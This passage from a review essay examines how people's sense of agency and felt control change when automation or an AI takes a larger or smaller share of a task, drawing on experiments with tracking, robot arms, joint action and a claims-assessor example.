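The loss is larger than the gain when the load is light, but smaller when it is heavy. Zanatto and colleagues did not compare G with L, but the effect of load differed between levels (p = 0.021), so the shape probably changed. In *Human-machine sense of agency*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) used shorter delays, of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds, and again found the strongest binding with little automation and a light load. The effect of delay also differed between levels. If something similar holds for AI-assisted decisions, an assessor's asymmetry could reverse between a quiet morning and a busy afternoon. Nobody has tested that, and these results concern the timing of a keypress.

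### When the operator keeps steering

The curve looks different when people keep moving the controls and the machine corrects the result. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes two experiments by Ueda and colleagues, each with 30 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer removed a third of the distance between the cursor and the centre at 33% automation, and nine-tenths at 90%. At 100%, the cursor followed the centre whatever the person did. The researchers did not tell participants about this help. Participants had to keep using the joystick at every level, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial, they rated their control over the cursor from 1 to 7.

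In the first experiment, people felt more in control with 33% help than with no help. Ratings at 66% did not differ significantly from those at 33% or with no help, and ratings at 100% were lower than with no help. In the second experiment, ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those with no help, while ratings at 95% and 100% were lower.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) cites this as evidence that the effect of automation is non-linear and turns harmful above 90%. More exactly, 90% was the highest level tested at which people did not feel significantly less control than without help. Their ratings peaked earlier and had begun to fall before 80%.

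A curve that rises and then falls gives an unusual asymmetry. For someone who starts at 33%, G is negative because removing the help lowers her sense of control. From 66%, halving the help makes little difference to it, but going to full automation lowers it a lot. Even in this experiment, the loss isn't larger from every starting point. Moving from 95% down to 90% raised the sense of control by 0.74 standard deviations of the individual differences, and moving from 95% up to 100% lowered it by 0.64, which is almost symmetrical.

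Limerick and colleagues describe a related experiment by Coyle and colleagues, in which people received help with aiming a mouse. Binding persisted with mild assistance but weakened significantly at the medium and high settings. Starting from the mild setting, adding assistance would therefore change binding more than removing it would.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, by contrast, agency did not rise at any level of help. Collier, Narayan and Admoni had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The arm followed a mixture of two commands:

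executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

Participants tried α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing which was which, and rated four statements about their agency at each. The p-values for neighbouring settings on the statement about controlling the arm's movement were:

| Step in α | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.135 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.00005 |
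| 0.75 to 1 | 0.135 |

The other three statements gave the same pattern, with significant differences only in the middle. This suggests but does not establish an S-shaped curve like the assessor's in the earlier example, where the loss is larger from 0.25 and the gain is larger from 0.75. A non-significant step can still be real, and the researchers' tests made small differences harder to detect by treating each person's five ratings as if they came from five different people.

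The S-shape could come from the way the robot mixes the commands. Suppose the user and the robot push equally hard at right angles to each other. The arm then departs from the user's direction by about 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 at 0.5, 72 at 0.75 and 90 at 1. Equal steps in α therefore change the angle by about 18, 27, 27 and 18 degrees. Collier and colleagues found that people reported less agency when the arm departed further from their command. So agency might fall in a straight line with the angle and still look S-shaped against α. The four changes in angle are more nearly equal when the user's and the robot's directions are closer together.

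Sharing control with another person has produced something much closer to a straight line. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), Fribourg and colleagues had 24 men work in pairs, with both members of a pair moving the same virtual arm. Its position was a weighted average of their two hands, and each man's share was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. After every trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. The fitted lines for two of the tasks were

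- each person free to choose a target: rating = 1.77 + 0.0487 × share
- both given the same target: rating = 2.94 + 0.0379 × share

Each additional quarter of the control thus raised the rating by about 1.2 points when the partners could have different targets and by 0.95 when they had to share one. With a shared target, the line also predicts a rating of almost 3 for someone with no control. The true relation could still curve slightly, since a straight line fits a gentle curve quite well, but these data give little reason to expect a large difference between G and L at any starting level. Because ratings changed less with a shared target, an assessor who agrees with her AI about nearly every claim might also notice less change in either direction, though that is an inference from moving an arm with a human partner.

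### A worked example

*SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) reports enough figures to calculate the asymmetry from more than one starting point. It studied virtual fixtures, forces that a machine applies to guide the operator's hand along a path. Twelve volunteers held a stylus on a motorised arm and followed a moving point in three dimensions for 60 seconds in each of eight modes. One mode used conventional guidance, one used none, and the other six used a controller with an adjustable setting, τ, that makes the guidance softer as it increases. Participants rated their agency on ten items, each from 1 to 7.

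| Guidance | Mean agency | Approximate tracking error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.05 | 9 |
| τ = 0 | 2.68 | 9 |
| τ = 1 | 3.68 | 9 |
| τ = 2 | 5.39 | 9 |
| τ = 3 | 5.28 | 9 |
| τ = 5 | 5.66 | 11 |
| τ = 8 | 6.18 | 14 |
| None | 6.37 | 15 |

Starting from τ = 2, removing the guidance altogether produces a gain of 0.98 (6.37 − 5.39), and making it firmer, at τ = 1, produces a loss of 1.71 (5.39 − 3.68). The loss is larger than the gain, whereas in the legal study's ratings of control it was smaller.

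The order reverses when the starting point is τ = 1. Softening the guidance to τ = 2 gains 1.71, and hardening it to τ = 0 loses 1.00. The figure of 1.71 appears in both calculations because it is the difference between τ = 1 and τ = 2, which is a loss for someone who starts at τ = 2 and a gain for someone who starts at τ = 1.

The two steps from τ = 2 differ in size, and τ is a poor measure of the difference because no guidance corresponds to an infinitely large τ. A better measure is how strongly the machine corrects errors. In a simple one-dimensional version of the controller's equations, this strength is proportional to 1/(1 + kτ), where k is a positive constant that depends on the set-up. If k is 1, the strength is a half at τ = 1, a third at τ = 2 and zero without guidance, so removing the guidance changes it by a third and making the guidance firmer changes it by only a sixth. Removal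 is the bigger step for any value of k. Making the guidance firmer was therefore the smaller step by this measure, yet it caused the larger change in agency, so allowing for step size would make the asymmetry greater.

People tracked the point equally well at τ = 1 and τ = 2, but without guidance their error rose from about 9 to 15 millimetres. If doing badly makes people feel less in control, the larger error hid part of the gain. The study also had only 12 participants, with one trial per mode, and Inui and Ryu did not test whether the gain and the loss differed.

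### Why the curves have different shapes

One reason is that a person and a machine can divide control of a continuous movement more finely than they can divide a choice. At 90% automation in the tracking task, the cursor still responded a little to every push of the joystick. Vantrepotte and colleagues used a task with no intermediate levels. Participants pressed a left or right arrow key to avoid a cloud of moving dots, but on half of the trials the computer had already chosen the arrow and they only had to press it. Two conditions can't show whether the sense of agency changes along a straight line or a curve as automation increases.

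Reducing the number of options takes away a choice more gradually. Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with only one. An AI could similarly offer the assessor a shortlist of three payouts, then two, then one. The step from two to one may well reduce her sense of agency more than the step from three to two, because it ends her choice. But the experiment gives only the order of the three conditions, so it doesn't show which drop is larger.

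How agency changes also depends on whether the assistance helps people do better at their task. In the tracking task, the assistance reduced an error that people could see and wanted to avoid. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) likewise reports higher agency ratings with assistance than without it, and attributes them largely to success at the task. Agency ratings did not differ significantly between two forms of assistance that led to equal performance.

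In the robot study, people felt less agency when the arm had more autonomy, even though it performed better by taking a shorter path (path length and agency correlated at 0.52). Perhaps a short path mattered more to the researchers than to the participants, since participants also succeeded if they steered the arm to the can by a longer route. If so, better performance raises an operator's sense of agency when it brings her closer to her own goal. An AI that makes an assessor faster may then not increase her sense of agency if she cares mainly about getting the claim right.

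In tasks with stages, the order in which the machine takes over also matters. The flight simulator automated the choice of heading first and the final button press last. If Berberian and colleagues had reversed the order, the same functions might have produced a differently shaped curve. The legal study also handed over the recommendation at its first step, which may be why that step lowered perceived control so much. A company that let its AI send payments before letting it recommend them might find that the first step lowers perceived control only a little. There is therefore no reason to expect a single curve for AI assistance to apply to every office.

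### Where the rating scale runs out

The upper limit of a rating scale can create an asymmetry in the ratings that isn't there in people's experience. In the stylus study, the mean agency rating at τ = 2 was 5.39 on a scale that ends at 7. The mean could rise by at most 1.61, so no gain from that starting point could have matched the loss of 1.71.

A ceiling can hide part of a gain even when the average is below the top of the scale. Suppose three operators give ratings of 3, 5 and 7 at the middle level, and each would go up by two points when the AI takes a smaller part. The third is already at the maximum, so the new ratings are 5, 7 and 7. The average rises from 5 to 6.33 instead of 7, and a third of the real gain is lost. A floor can hide part of a loss in the same way when people already feel almost no control. A straight line with a ceiling at one end and a floor at the other looks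 like an S, which could also explain the results with the robot arm. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many people chose the highest or lowest answer at each level.

Binding has no maximum score, but its range can also be limited. In the flight simulator, automation significantly affected interval estimates when the real delay was 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, but not when it was 750. Berberian and colleagues doubt that this was a floor effect, because 750 milliseconds is long compared with the delays in earlier binding experiments.

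The number of possible answers can also affect the shape. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, scales with many points may give a more linear pattern than yes-or-no questions. People may also not treat the points as equally far apart. If the ratings at three levels are 6, 5 and 3, then G is 1 and L is 2. But if each extra point stood for a doubling of felt control, felt control at the three levels would be in the ratio 64:32:8. On that scale, G would be 32 and L only 24.

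Such stretching cannot remove the result at 33% automation in the tracking task. People felt more control with that much help than with none, so taking the help away would lower their sense of agency on any scale that keeps the answers in the same order. Stretching could much more easily remove an asymmetry in which both numbers are positive and one is somewhat larger.

### What curvature can't explain

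If an assessor's sense of agency depends only on how large a part the AI currently takes, then she should regain exactly what she lost when the AI takes a larger part and later returns to its original one. This holds whatever the shape of the curve relating the two. But in the joint-action experiment, people's sense of agency rose a lot when a partner left and didn't fall when one joined. Unless practice explains that difference, their sense of agency must also have depended on whether they had previously acted alone or with a partner.

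The experiments behind the curves were not designed to detect such path dependence. Zanatto and colleagues' online participants each experienced only one level. Berberian, Ueda and their colleagues varied the order of the levels, so the effect of any particular previous level mostly averages out. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, every trial began with both participants in full control of their own avatars, so its straight lines show changes from a single starting level.

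Some of these data could still provide an easy first check. In the tracking task, people rated 36 short trials in random order, so one could compare ratings of the 33% automation trials that immediately followed full automation with ratings of those that immediately followed unaided control. If they differ, the previous level of automation affects the rating, at least for the next 17 seconds or so. This carry-over might have little to do with how an assessor feels after months with the same AI.

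*Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) gives another reason to take path dependence seriously. Twenty-four people interacted with virtual humans, and control of a virtual human could switch between a computer and a real person partway through. The participants then watched recordings and used a slider to continuously rate the virtual human's agency. Their ratings stayed close to what the researchers had first told them and to their early impressions, and showed no sign of changing after control switched. How likeable and socially present the virtual human seemed depended more on how much of the interaction the real person had controlled.

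These were judgements about someone else's agency, and nobody warned participants during the interaction that control might change, so some may not have noticed. But if operators judge their own agency in the same way, an assessor whose AI starts taking a smaller or larger part would still feel as much agency as she did at the middle level. Both G and L would then be close to zero just after the change, however steep or bent the fixed-level curve is.

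## Which cognitive processes could make the two directions differ?

Explaining why an operator's previous level should affect what she feels now requires an account of how the sense of agency arises. Psychologists have several, but they developed them mainly to explain what people feel when they press a button and something happens. We therefore mostly have to infer what these accounts imply for an AI whose role changes.

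Suppose that the claims assessor again starts at the middle level, with the AI that recommends a payout.

### Matching effects to predictions

According to the comparator model, people feel that they caused something when it happens as their brain predicted. When someone intends to switch on a lamp, her brain sends a command to her arm muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what she is about to feel and see. It then compares the prediction with what she actually feels and sees. If the switch clicks and the lamp lights up at once, she feels that she did it, but this feeling is weaker if the light comes on two seconds late.

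A 2017 review, *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, describes another comparison, between what a person wants and what she predicts her movement will achieve. She can use this comparison to correct a movement that is going wrong, and it may underlie her feeling of control while she acts.

An AI's recommendation hardly affects the match between what the assessor expects and what happens. When she clicks "approve", her hand moves as she expected and the confirmation appears, whether she or the AI worked out the 3,200 euros. If her sense of agency depends only on that match, it doesn't increase when the AI stops making recommendations, so G is zero. L is large because an automatic payment follows no movement of hers, so there is nothing to compare.

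The prediction for G looks wrong. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, ratings fell as soon as the computer chose the heading, although participants still set it and pressed the button. The model could account for this if it compared decisions as well as movements. The assessor's sense of agency would then depend on how often the AI recommends the payout she had in mind, and an AI that always agreed with her would not reduce it.

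An experiment in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* separated the choice from the keypress. People moved a character left or right to collect points. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction and the character moved. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After a correction for the length of the interval between keypress and voice, the 47 people in the analysis underestimated it by about 42 milliseconds, with no significant difference between the conditions. But their ratings showed that they mostly felt they had caused the movement when they chose the direction, and mostly felt they had not when the computer chose it, even if they won points.

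People who pressed the space bar may have rated their control low because they didn't choose which way the character would go or, as the comparator model would explain it, because they couldn't predict it. An AI recommendation would separate these two explanations. The assessor sees the 3,200 euros before she clicks, so she can predict the outcome without having chosen it.

The comparator also gives a reason for path dependence. People learn their predictions from experience, so any new version of the claims system will at first surprise the assessor, and surprise lowers her sense of agency whether the AI's role has grown or shrunk. Suppose a one-step change in the AI's role shifts her agency rating by 2 points, and surprise lowers it by half a point. Her rating will at first rise by 1.5 points when the AI's role shrinks and fall by 2.5 when it grows. Once she has learned how the new version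 behaves, the rise and the fall will both be 2 points.

### Averaging the available cues

Cue integration treats a successful prediction as one piece of evidence among several. As Pagliari and colleagues note, people rely on a variety of cues, including internal ones such as motor signals. Other cues come from outside, for example when a screen tells the assessor that the AI prepared the decision. The usual formula is a weighted average:

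A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ), with rᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the amount of agency that cue i indicates, σᵢ² is the variance of its errors and rᵢ is its reliability. A cue that is twice as reliable gets twice the weight. If the errors are independent and every cue is right on average, these weights give the least noisy average.

Path dependence arises if one of the cues is an expectation from the AI's previous participation level. In this invented example, the current cues indicate an agency of 8 at the low level, 6 at the middle and 4 at the high level. The expectation has a reliability of 1. The current cues have a reliability of 3 at the low level, where the assessor makes most judgements herself and so has plenty of evidence of her own part. Their reliability is 2 at the middle level and 1 at the high level, where she does very little.

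| Change | Current cues | Expectation | Calculation | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle to low | 8 | 6 | (3 × 8 + 1 × 6) / 4 | 7.5 |
| Middle to high | 4 | 6 | (1 × 4 + 1 × 6) / 2 | 5.0 |
| Low to middle | 6 | 8 | (2 × 6 + 1 × 8) / 3 | 6.7 |
| High to middle | 6 | 4 | (2 × 6 + 1 × 4) / 3 | 5.3 |

An assessor who has always worked at the middle level has an agency of 6. Her gain is 1.5 and her loss is 1, although both would be 2 without the old expectation. The loss is smaller because weak evidence at the high level gives the old expectation more weight. If the current cues had a reliability of 1 at every level, the gain and loss would both be 1, so carry-over alone doesn't create an asymmetry.

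The last two rows show path dependence. At the same level, assessors who came from the low level feel more agency than those who came from the high level, because each group's expectations shift its ratings towards its earlier ones (averaging). If assessors instead judge the current level against the previous one (contrast), the order should reverse, so comparing the two groups' ratings could distinguish averaging from contrast.

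Repeating the measurement over several weeks would help tell carry-over from surprise. Both should fade, and both at first make the gain in sense of agency smaller, but carry-over initially makes the loss smaller while surprise makes it larger.

Some evidence suggests that expectations affect binding. Moore and Haggard (2008) varied how likely a keypress was to produce a tone. When a tone was likely, people perceived their keypress as later than it was, even on trials without a tone. When a tone was less likely, this shift occurred only when the tone came. People therefore seem to combine predictions with what they learn afterwards. If participants in the joint-action experiment still expected sole control after a partner joined, that could also explain why their sense of agency did not fall.

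### Choosing easily and choosing for oneself

The comparator can't produce a sense of agency until there is an effect to compare. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews behavioural and brain-imaging data suggesting that the sense of agency also depends on an earlier stage, when people select what to do. On this account, an action that is easy to select feels more like one's own, however predictable its effects are. Researchers call this ease the fluency of action selection.

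Unusually, the fluency account predicts that an assessor's sense of agency can fall when the AI steps back. If the AI recommends the payout she was already leaning towards, it makes her choice easier and should strengthen her sense of agency. When it stops making recommendations, she has to choose without that help, so G could be negative on difficult claims. G would be close to zero on easy claims, and positive if the AI had often contradicted her, because stepping back removes a conflict. When the AI steps in and pays claims itself, she can only choose whether to veto a payment, so L should be large if easy choices had supported her sense of agency before.

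An assessor who has followed recommendations for two years may find it harder to choose alone than one who has always done so. If so, her sense of agency would rise by less than the fixed-level difference when the AI's part shrinks, at least until she is back in practice.

*Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues, 2017) offers a model for testing this. Its three experiments, based on a computer game, varied how fluently people processed what they saw, how ambiguous it was and how strongly the possible responses conflicted. A study of insurance claims could do the same by blurring the invoices, picking cases at the edge of the policy, or having the AI recommend payouts that assessors would normally reject. If recommendations strengthen the sense of agency only when the choice is hard, fluency is a likely reason.

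Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, emphasizes who formed the intention. Kong separates agency over outcomes and bodily movements from decision-level agency, the experience of originating and committing to a decision. People can have decision-level agency without moving, for example when they make up their minds or deliberately refrain from acting.

Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower ratings of decision-level agency and leave outcome-based measures unchanged. For the assessor, G should therefore be positive when she rates how far a decision was her own, even if the recommendation made it easier. Her rating of how far she caused the payment should hardly change. L depends on how carefully she reviews the claims she could veto. She still makes a decision when she considers a claim and lets the payment through, but she makes almost none if she hardly looks at the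 claims.

So a helpful recommendation on a difficult claim increases fluency but reduces decision-level agency, because it makes the choice easier but means that the assessor didn't originate it. These effects could cancel out in answers to a single question about "control", so researchers would have to ask separately how easy the choice was, how far it was hers and how far she caused the outcome.

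Kong's conceptual paper reports no new experiment. It cites a study in which people reported about the same agency over a sound whether they believed a thought or a movement had triggered it. It also cites evidence that coercion can weaken binding even when people carry out the action normally. Both findings suggest that agency involves more than movement, but neither involved AI suggestions.

The framework also leaves unclear an important case, in which an AI talks the assessor out of her first choice. Kong expects suggestions not to affect agency over outcomes, but expects disturbances at the decision level, such as an abrupt change of intention, to affect agency over both actions and outcomes. This case involves both a suggestion and a change of intention, and Kong doesn't say how strong a suggestion must be before it affects agency beyond the decision level.

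### A partner who could act

Choosing can also become harder because someone else might act first. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) starts from work by Beyer and colleagues, who had people stop a ball before it rolled off a slope. Participants felt less control when they believed that a partner in the next room could also stop it. Beyer and colleagues think that considering what the partner might do makes it harder to decide whether to act, and that this difficulty weakens people's sense of agency. Ciardo and colleagues found a similar effect with a robot, but not with a mechanical pump.

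Le and colleagues tested whether the robot had to be physically present. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They worked alone in some blocks and with a partner called Bobby in others. Bobby was shown as a smiling emoji, and participants believed it could also stop the circle. It was a program that responded on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

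In the first experiment, the 123 people in the analysis felt less control with the partner (63.5 on a scale from 1 to 100) than alone (68.7). After each trial, participants held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between a tone and the circle's change of colour. On average they reproduced 98% of the true interval when alone and 91% with the partner, so binding, unlike felt control, was stronger with the partner. Both differences appeared again in a second experiment with 102 people.

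The second experiment also included a partner who could only watch. People then rated their felt control at 69.7, close to the 71.6 they reported alone and well above the 62.0 they reported when the partner could act. The partner's ability to act therefore evidently lowered the ratings. The binding data are less clear. When alone, people reproduced 89% of the interval, compared with 87% with the watching partner and 84% with the partner who could act. The figure for the watching partner did not differ significantly from either of the others. The evidence that a partner who can act strengthens binding is also modest, with a Bayes factor of only 3 across both experiments.

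Both experiments kept only the trials on which participants had stopped the circle themselves by pressing the key, and participants still felt less in control when a partner might have stopped it. However, the program stopped only large circles, so it probably removed some of the late presses that would have lost participants the fewest points. The remaining presses may have had worse results, which could lower ratings without any interference.

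On this account, whether an AI can act on a claim matters more than how often it does. An AI that only recommends can't pay claims, so taking its recommendations away removes little interference, and G is small. Letting it pay claims gives it the power to act before the assessor does, so L is larger. If it later returns to recommending, she may keep wondering whether it will intervene, and her sense of agency may not recover fully until she is sure that it can't.

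The first experiment had a third condition, in which the circle simply stopped by itself and felt control was 32.1. Treating the conditions as low, middle and high participation gives

G = 68.7 − 63.5 = 5.2

L = 63.5 − 32.1 = 31.4

The loss is six times the gain, but the steps are very unequal because the machine's share rises from zero to about 30%, then to 100%. The middle average also excludes the trials on which the partner stopped the circle. If people had rated those at 32.1 as well, the middle average would be about 54, G would be 14.6 and L would be 22. The gain would then be larger than the loss per unit of the machine's share. With binding, G is negative and L is positive, because binding was strongest in the middle condition. No one switched levels the way an office switches software. Le and colleagues varied the order of the blocks but report no analysis of whether order mattered.

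It is also unclear which AI systems count as partners. Ciardo's result with the pump suggests that people must see a system as acting intentionally, and Le and colleagues gave their AI a name, Bobby, and a face to encourage this. But people who generally attribute minds to machines did not report less control with Bobby than others did (the correlation was −0.04). Unnamed claims-processing software might interfere as much as Bobby, or no more than the pump.

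### Acting as a pair

People who act together sometimes say "we did it", and some researchers believe that their individual senses of agency can merge into a collective one, which they call we-agency. If an assessor felt this with her AI, its decisions would feel partly hers, so her sense of agency might change little whether the AI did more of the work or less.

Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend abandoning the concept of we-agency until there is better evidence for it. The strong version requires people to feel less individual agency as collective agency takes over. But in a study in which people made the same movements in synchrony, they felt that they influenced each other, and their ratings of their own agency did not fall. Le Besnerais and colleagues propose that each partner keeps a sense of their own agency and also has a sense of the other's, and that the two are linked.

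They base the tie largely on experiments in which a computer or robot replaced a human partner, and binding disappeared for both the machine's contribution and the person's own. If the same happened with the assessor, adding an AI would reduce her agency by more than the share of the work it took over, and removing it completely would restore more. They also cite evidence that agency declines when one partner gives orders and the other carries them out. An AI that goes from recommending to deciding may turn a partnership into a similar relationship, which would make L larger than G.

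More recent experiments cast doubt on the evidence from binding. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), 46 students worked in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm and used it to press one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone. In some blocks, the students worked alone. In others, each pair shared a cursor placed at the average of their two positions. In a third kind of block, the partner was a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the student's arm towards it.

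Reported agency differed enormously. On a scale from −3 to 3, it averaged 2.57 alone, 0.24 with the other student and −2.24 with the computer. The estimated intervals between button and tone, however, showed no significant overall difference (p = 0.30):

| True interval (ms) | Alone (ms) | With the computer (ms) | With a person (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 314 | 341 | 387 |
| 500 | 489 | 491 | 507 |
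| 700 | 682 | 632 | 661 |

With either partner, students overestimated the short interval and underestimated the long one more than they did alone. A researcher who used only the 700-millisecond interval would therefore have found 50 milliseconds more binding with the computer than alone, while one who used only the 300-millisecond interval would have found 27 milliseconds less. Cue integration could explain this pattern, since people who find an interval harder to judge should rely more on the typical length.

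Of the 41 students whose estimates Woolford and Suzuki analysed, 22 felt that they had pressed the button intentionally when they shared the cursor with a person, and 19 felt that they had not. The 22 also showed stronger binding relative to their solo trials, by 0.82 standard deviations. When one partner reported more agency than the other, it was usually the one whose movements had led. Agency therefore seems to go mostly to the leader rather than being merged. With the computer, nearly all the students followed and nearly all reported little agency. That suggests an assessor could feel much less in control if her AI sets the course of each case, even if the two share the work equally. But the blocks always came in the same order, and students gave their ratings only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether working with an earlier partner changed how students felt with a later one.

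### Why ratings and binding disagree

In all three of these experiments with computers, the ratings changed but binding did not change in the same direction. Choosing the direction raised ratings but did not change binding. A computer that pulled people's arms greatly lowered ratings but did not change average time estimates. Bobby lowered ratings but strengthened binding.

Le and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing two processes. They take ratings to reflect a conscious judgement about responsibility, which falls when someone else might have acted, and binding to reflect how strongly the brain links an action to its effect. With Bobby, people could leave the circle to their partner, so pressing the key was more of a choice than when they were alone. Earlier work has found stronger binding when people have a choice. Le and colleagues also suggest that people may need to distinguish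 their own actions more sharply from a partner's.

Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding depends on how well people can predict the physical effects of a movement, so it need not measure agency. Pressing the virtual button felt much the same whoever had chosen it, so average estimates changed little. This explanation fits their own results and those from the arrow keys better than one based on choice, because choosing a direction should have strengthened binding and did not. It fits the result with Bobby less well, since the keypress and its effects were the same with and without him, although the difference between those two conditions is small enough to need replication.

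Either way, an asymmetry in binding could have the opposite sign to an asymmetry in felt control. If an AI gains the power to act, an assessor's ratings of control might fall while the binding between her click and the confirmation grows stronger.

### Where the predictions differ

The predictions in this table are for ratings. They assume that the assessor starts with recommendations and that the AI performs equally well throughout.

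| Account | G: the AI stops recommending | L: the AI starts paying claims | Effect of the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Near zero | Large | Surprise lowers agency after either change |
| Cue integration | Smaller at first than later | Smaller at first than later, perhaps more so | Ratings stay closer to the old level |
| Fluency of selection | Negative if good advice made hard choices easier | Large if no real choice remains | Choosing alone may be harder after long reliance on advice |
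| Decision-level agency | Positive for "the decision was mine" | Small if she considers each veto, otherwise large | No clear prediction |
| Interference | Small if the AI could only advise | Larger, because the AI can now act first | She may go on expecting it to intervene |
| Tied agencies | Small while the two work as partners | Large if the AI takes command | No clear prediction |

Most of these accounts allow L to exceed G, so finding that it does would do little to decide between them. The sign of G is more informative. When good recommendations on difficult claims stop, the simple comparator account predicts no change, the fluency account predicts a fall in agency, and Kong's account predicts that the decision will feel more like the assessor's own.

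No known experiment has tested the predictions about path dependence by changing an AI's part in a decision and following the same operators. Kong's prediction about AI suggestions is also still a proposal. Le and colleagues found that a partner's ability to act lowers felt control, but their task used a growing circle and held that ability at fixed levels. It is not known whether people feel the same about an AI that gains or loses the power to pay a claim. The role of loss aversion and reactance is also unknown. Both concern how much people mind a change in control, whereas the accounts above concern how much control people feel.

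## Do people value gaining control differently from losing it?

An assessor could rate her control two points higher when her AI takes a smaller part in a decision and two points lower when it takes a larger part, and still mind the loss much more than she enjoys the gain. Her ratings would therefore not show how much she values control. That shows in other ways, such as how much she would pay to keep it or how hard she would argue with a manager who took it away.

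Loss aversion and reactance are relevant to G and L only if people's feelings about a change affect how much control they report, which can easily happen with a questionnaire.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to react more strongly to losing something than to gaining the same amount of it. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe risky choices, gives the value of a change x from a reference point as

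v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. If α is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25 from choices between gambles for money. No known experiment has estimated either number for control, so the calculations below only illustrate the theory.

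Suppose the assessor's reference point is the control rating of 6 she gives when the AI recommends. Her rating would rise to 8 if the AI took a smaller part and fall to 4 if it took a larger one, so G and L are both 2. The gain has a value of 2^0.88 = 1.84 and the loss a value of −2.25 × 1.84 = −4.14, which means she minds the loss 2.25 times as much as she likes the gain. If her ratings also reflected these values, with a quarter of each added to the size of the change, the gain would measure 2.46 and the loss 3.04.

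Loss aversion predicts that people react more strongly when a partner steps in and they lose control than when the partner steps back and they gain it. In the joint-action experiment, the larger reaction came when the partner left, which counts against the idea that loss aversion shapes how much control people feel. The result is little evidence of how much they value control, because nobody asked them. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88, a gain has to be about 2.5 times as large as a loss to matter equally to people (2.25^(1/0.88) = 2.51). In the legal study, the gain in perceived control was only 1.8 times the loss, so someone this loss-averse would still mind losing control more than they welcomed gaining it.

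The prediction also depends on the reference point. An assessor who worked for years with an AI that only gathered evidence, and got the recommending version last month, may still regard 8 as normal. Her current 6 is then a loss of two points, with a value of −4.14. If the AI stepped back, she would return to 8 and regain the full 4.14. If it stepped in further, she would be four points down, at −7.62, a further drop of 3.48. With the same α and λ as before, the AI stepping back now has the larger effect.

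Loss aversion can explain either result if researchers are free to choose the reference point. To test it, they would have to ask assessors what they regard as normal before changing anything. Even then, the theory is hard to reconcile with the joint-action experiment, because the people who reported no fall in agency had learned the task alone and so had control to lose.

### Losing a freedom one expected to keep

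According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966), when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened or removed, they become motivated to restore it. They may want the lost option more than before, do the opposite of what someone recommends, or get angry with whoever interfered. The reaction should be stronger if the freedom mattered to them and they had counted on having it.

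This makes the starting level important. The assessor whose AI only recommends payouts chooses each one herself, and loses that choice when the AI starts to pay claims by itself. If the AI already pays claims and then stops accepting vetoes, she loses only a power she may hardly have used. A colleague who joined after automatic payment began never had the choice, so she has nothing to restore. If reactance affects ratings of control, assessors who have just lost the choice should rate their control lower than new colleagues who do the same work. A fixed-level comparison would then understate the loss.

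It also matters who made the change. An assessor who chooses to switch on automatic payment for a busy afternoon can switch it off again, but she can't reverse a change her manager imposes. Reducing the AI's role can also provoke reactance. For instance, if the company removes recommendations that she was free to consult or ignore, she does a larger share of the work but has one fewer option.

People seem to care a good deal about keeping at least some influence. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. If people value a little influence that much, removing the last of it should provoke the strongest reaction. But the people in that work were choosing whether to use an algorithm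 and had not lost a freedom they already had.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft to learn which freedoms people want to keep. They asked the developers what they wanted AI to do in their work and what they did not want it to handle, and placed the answers on Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale. They focused on two boundaries on that scale. At the action boundary, the AI goes from making suggestions to producing the work, which still needs the developer's approval. At the decision-making boundary, approval becomes optional.

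Most of the developers accepted AI that produced work under their oversight. Those who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let the AI act on it, and those who identified with a task were less likely to let the AI make the decisions.

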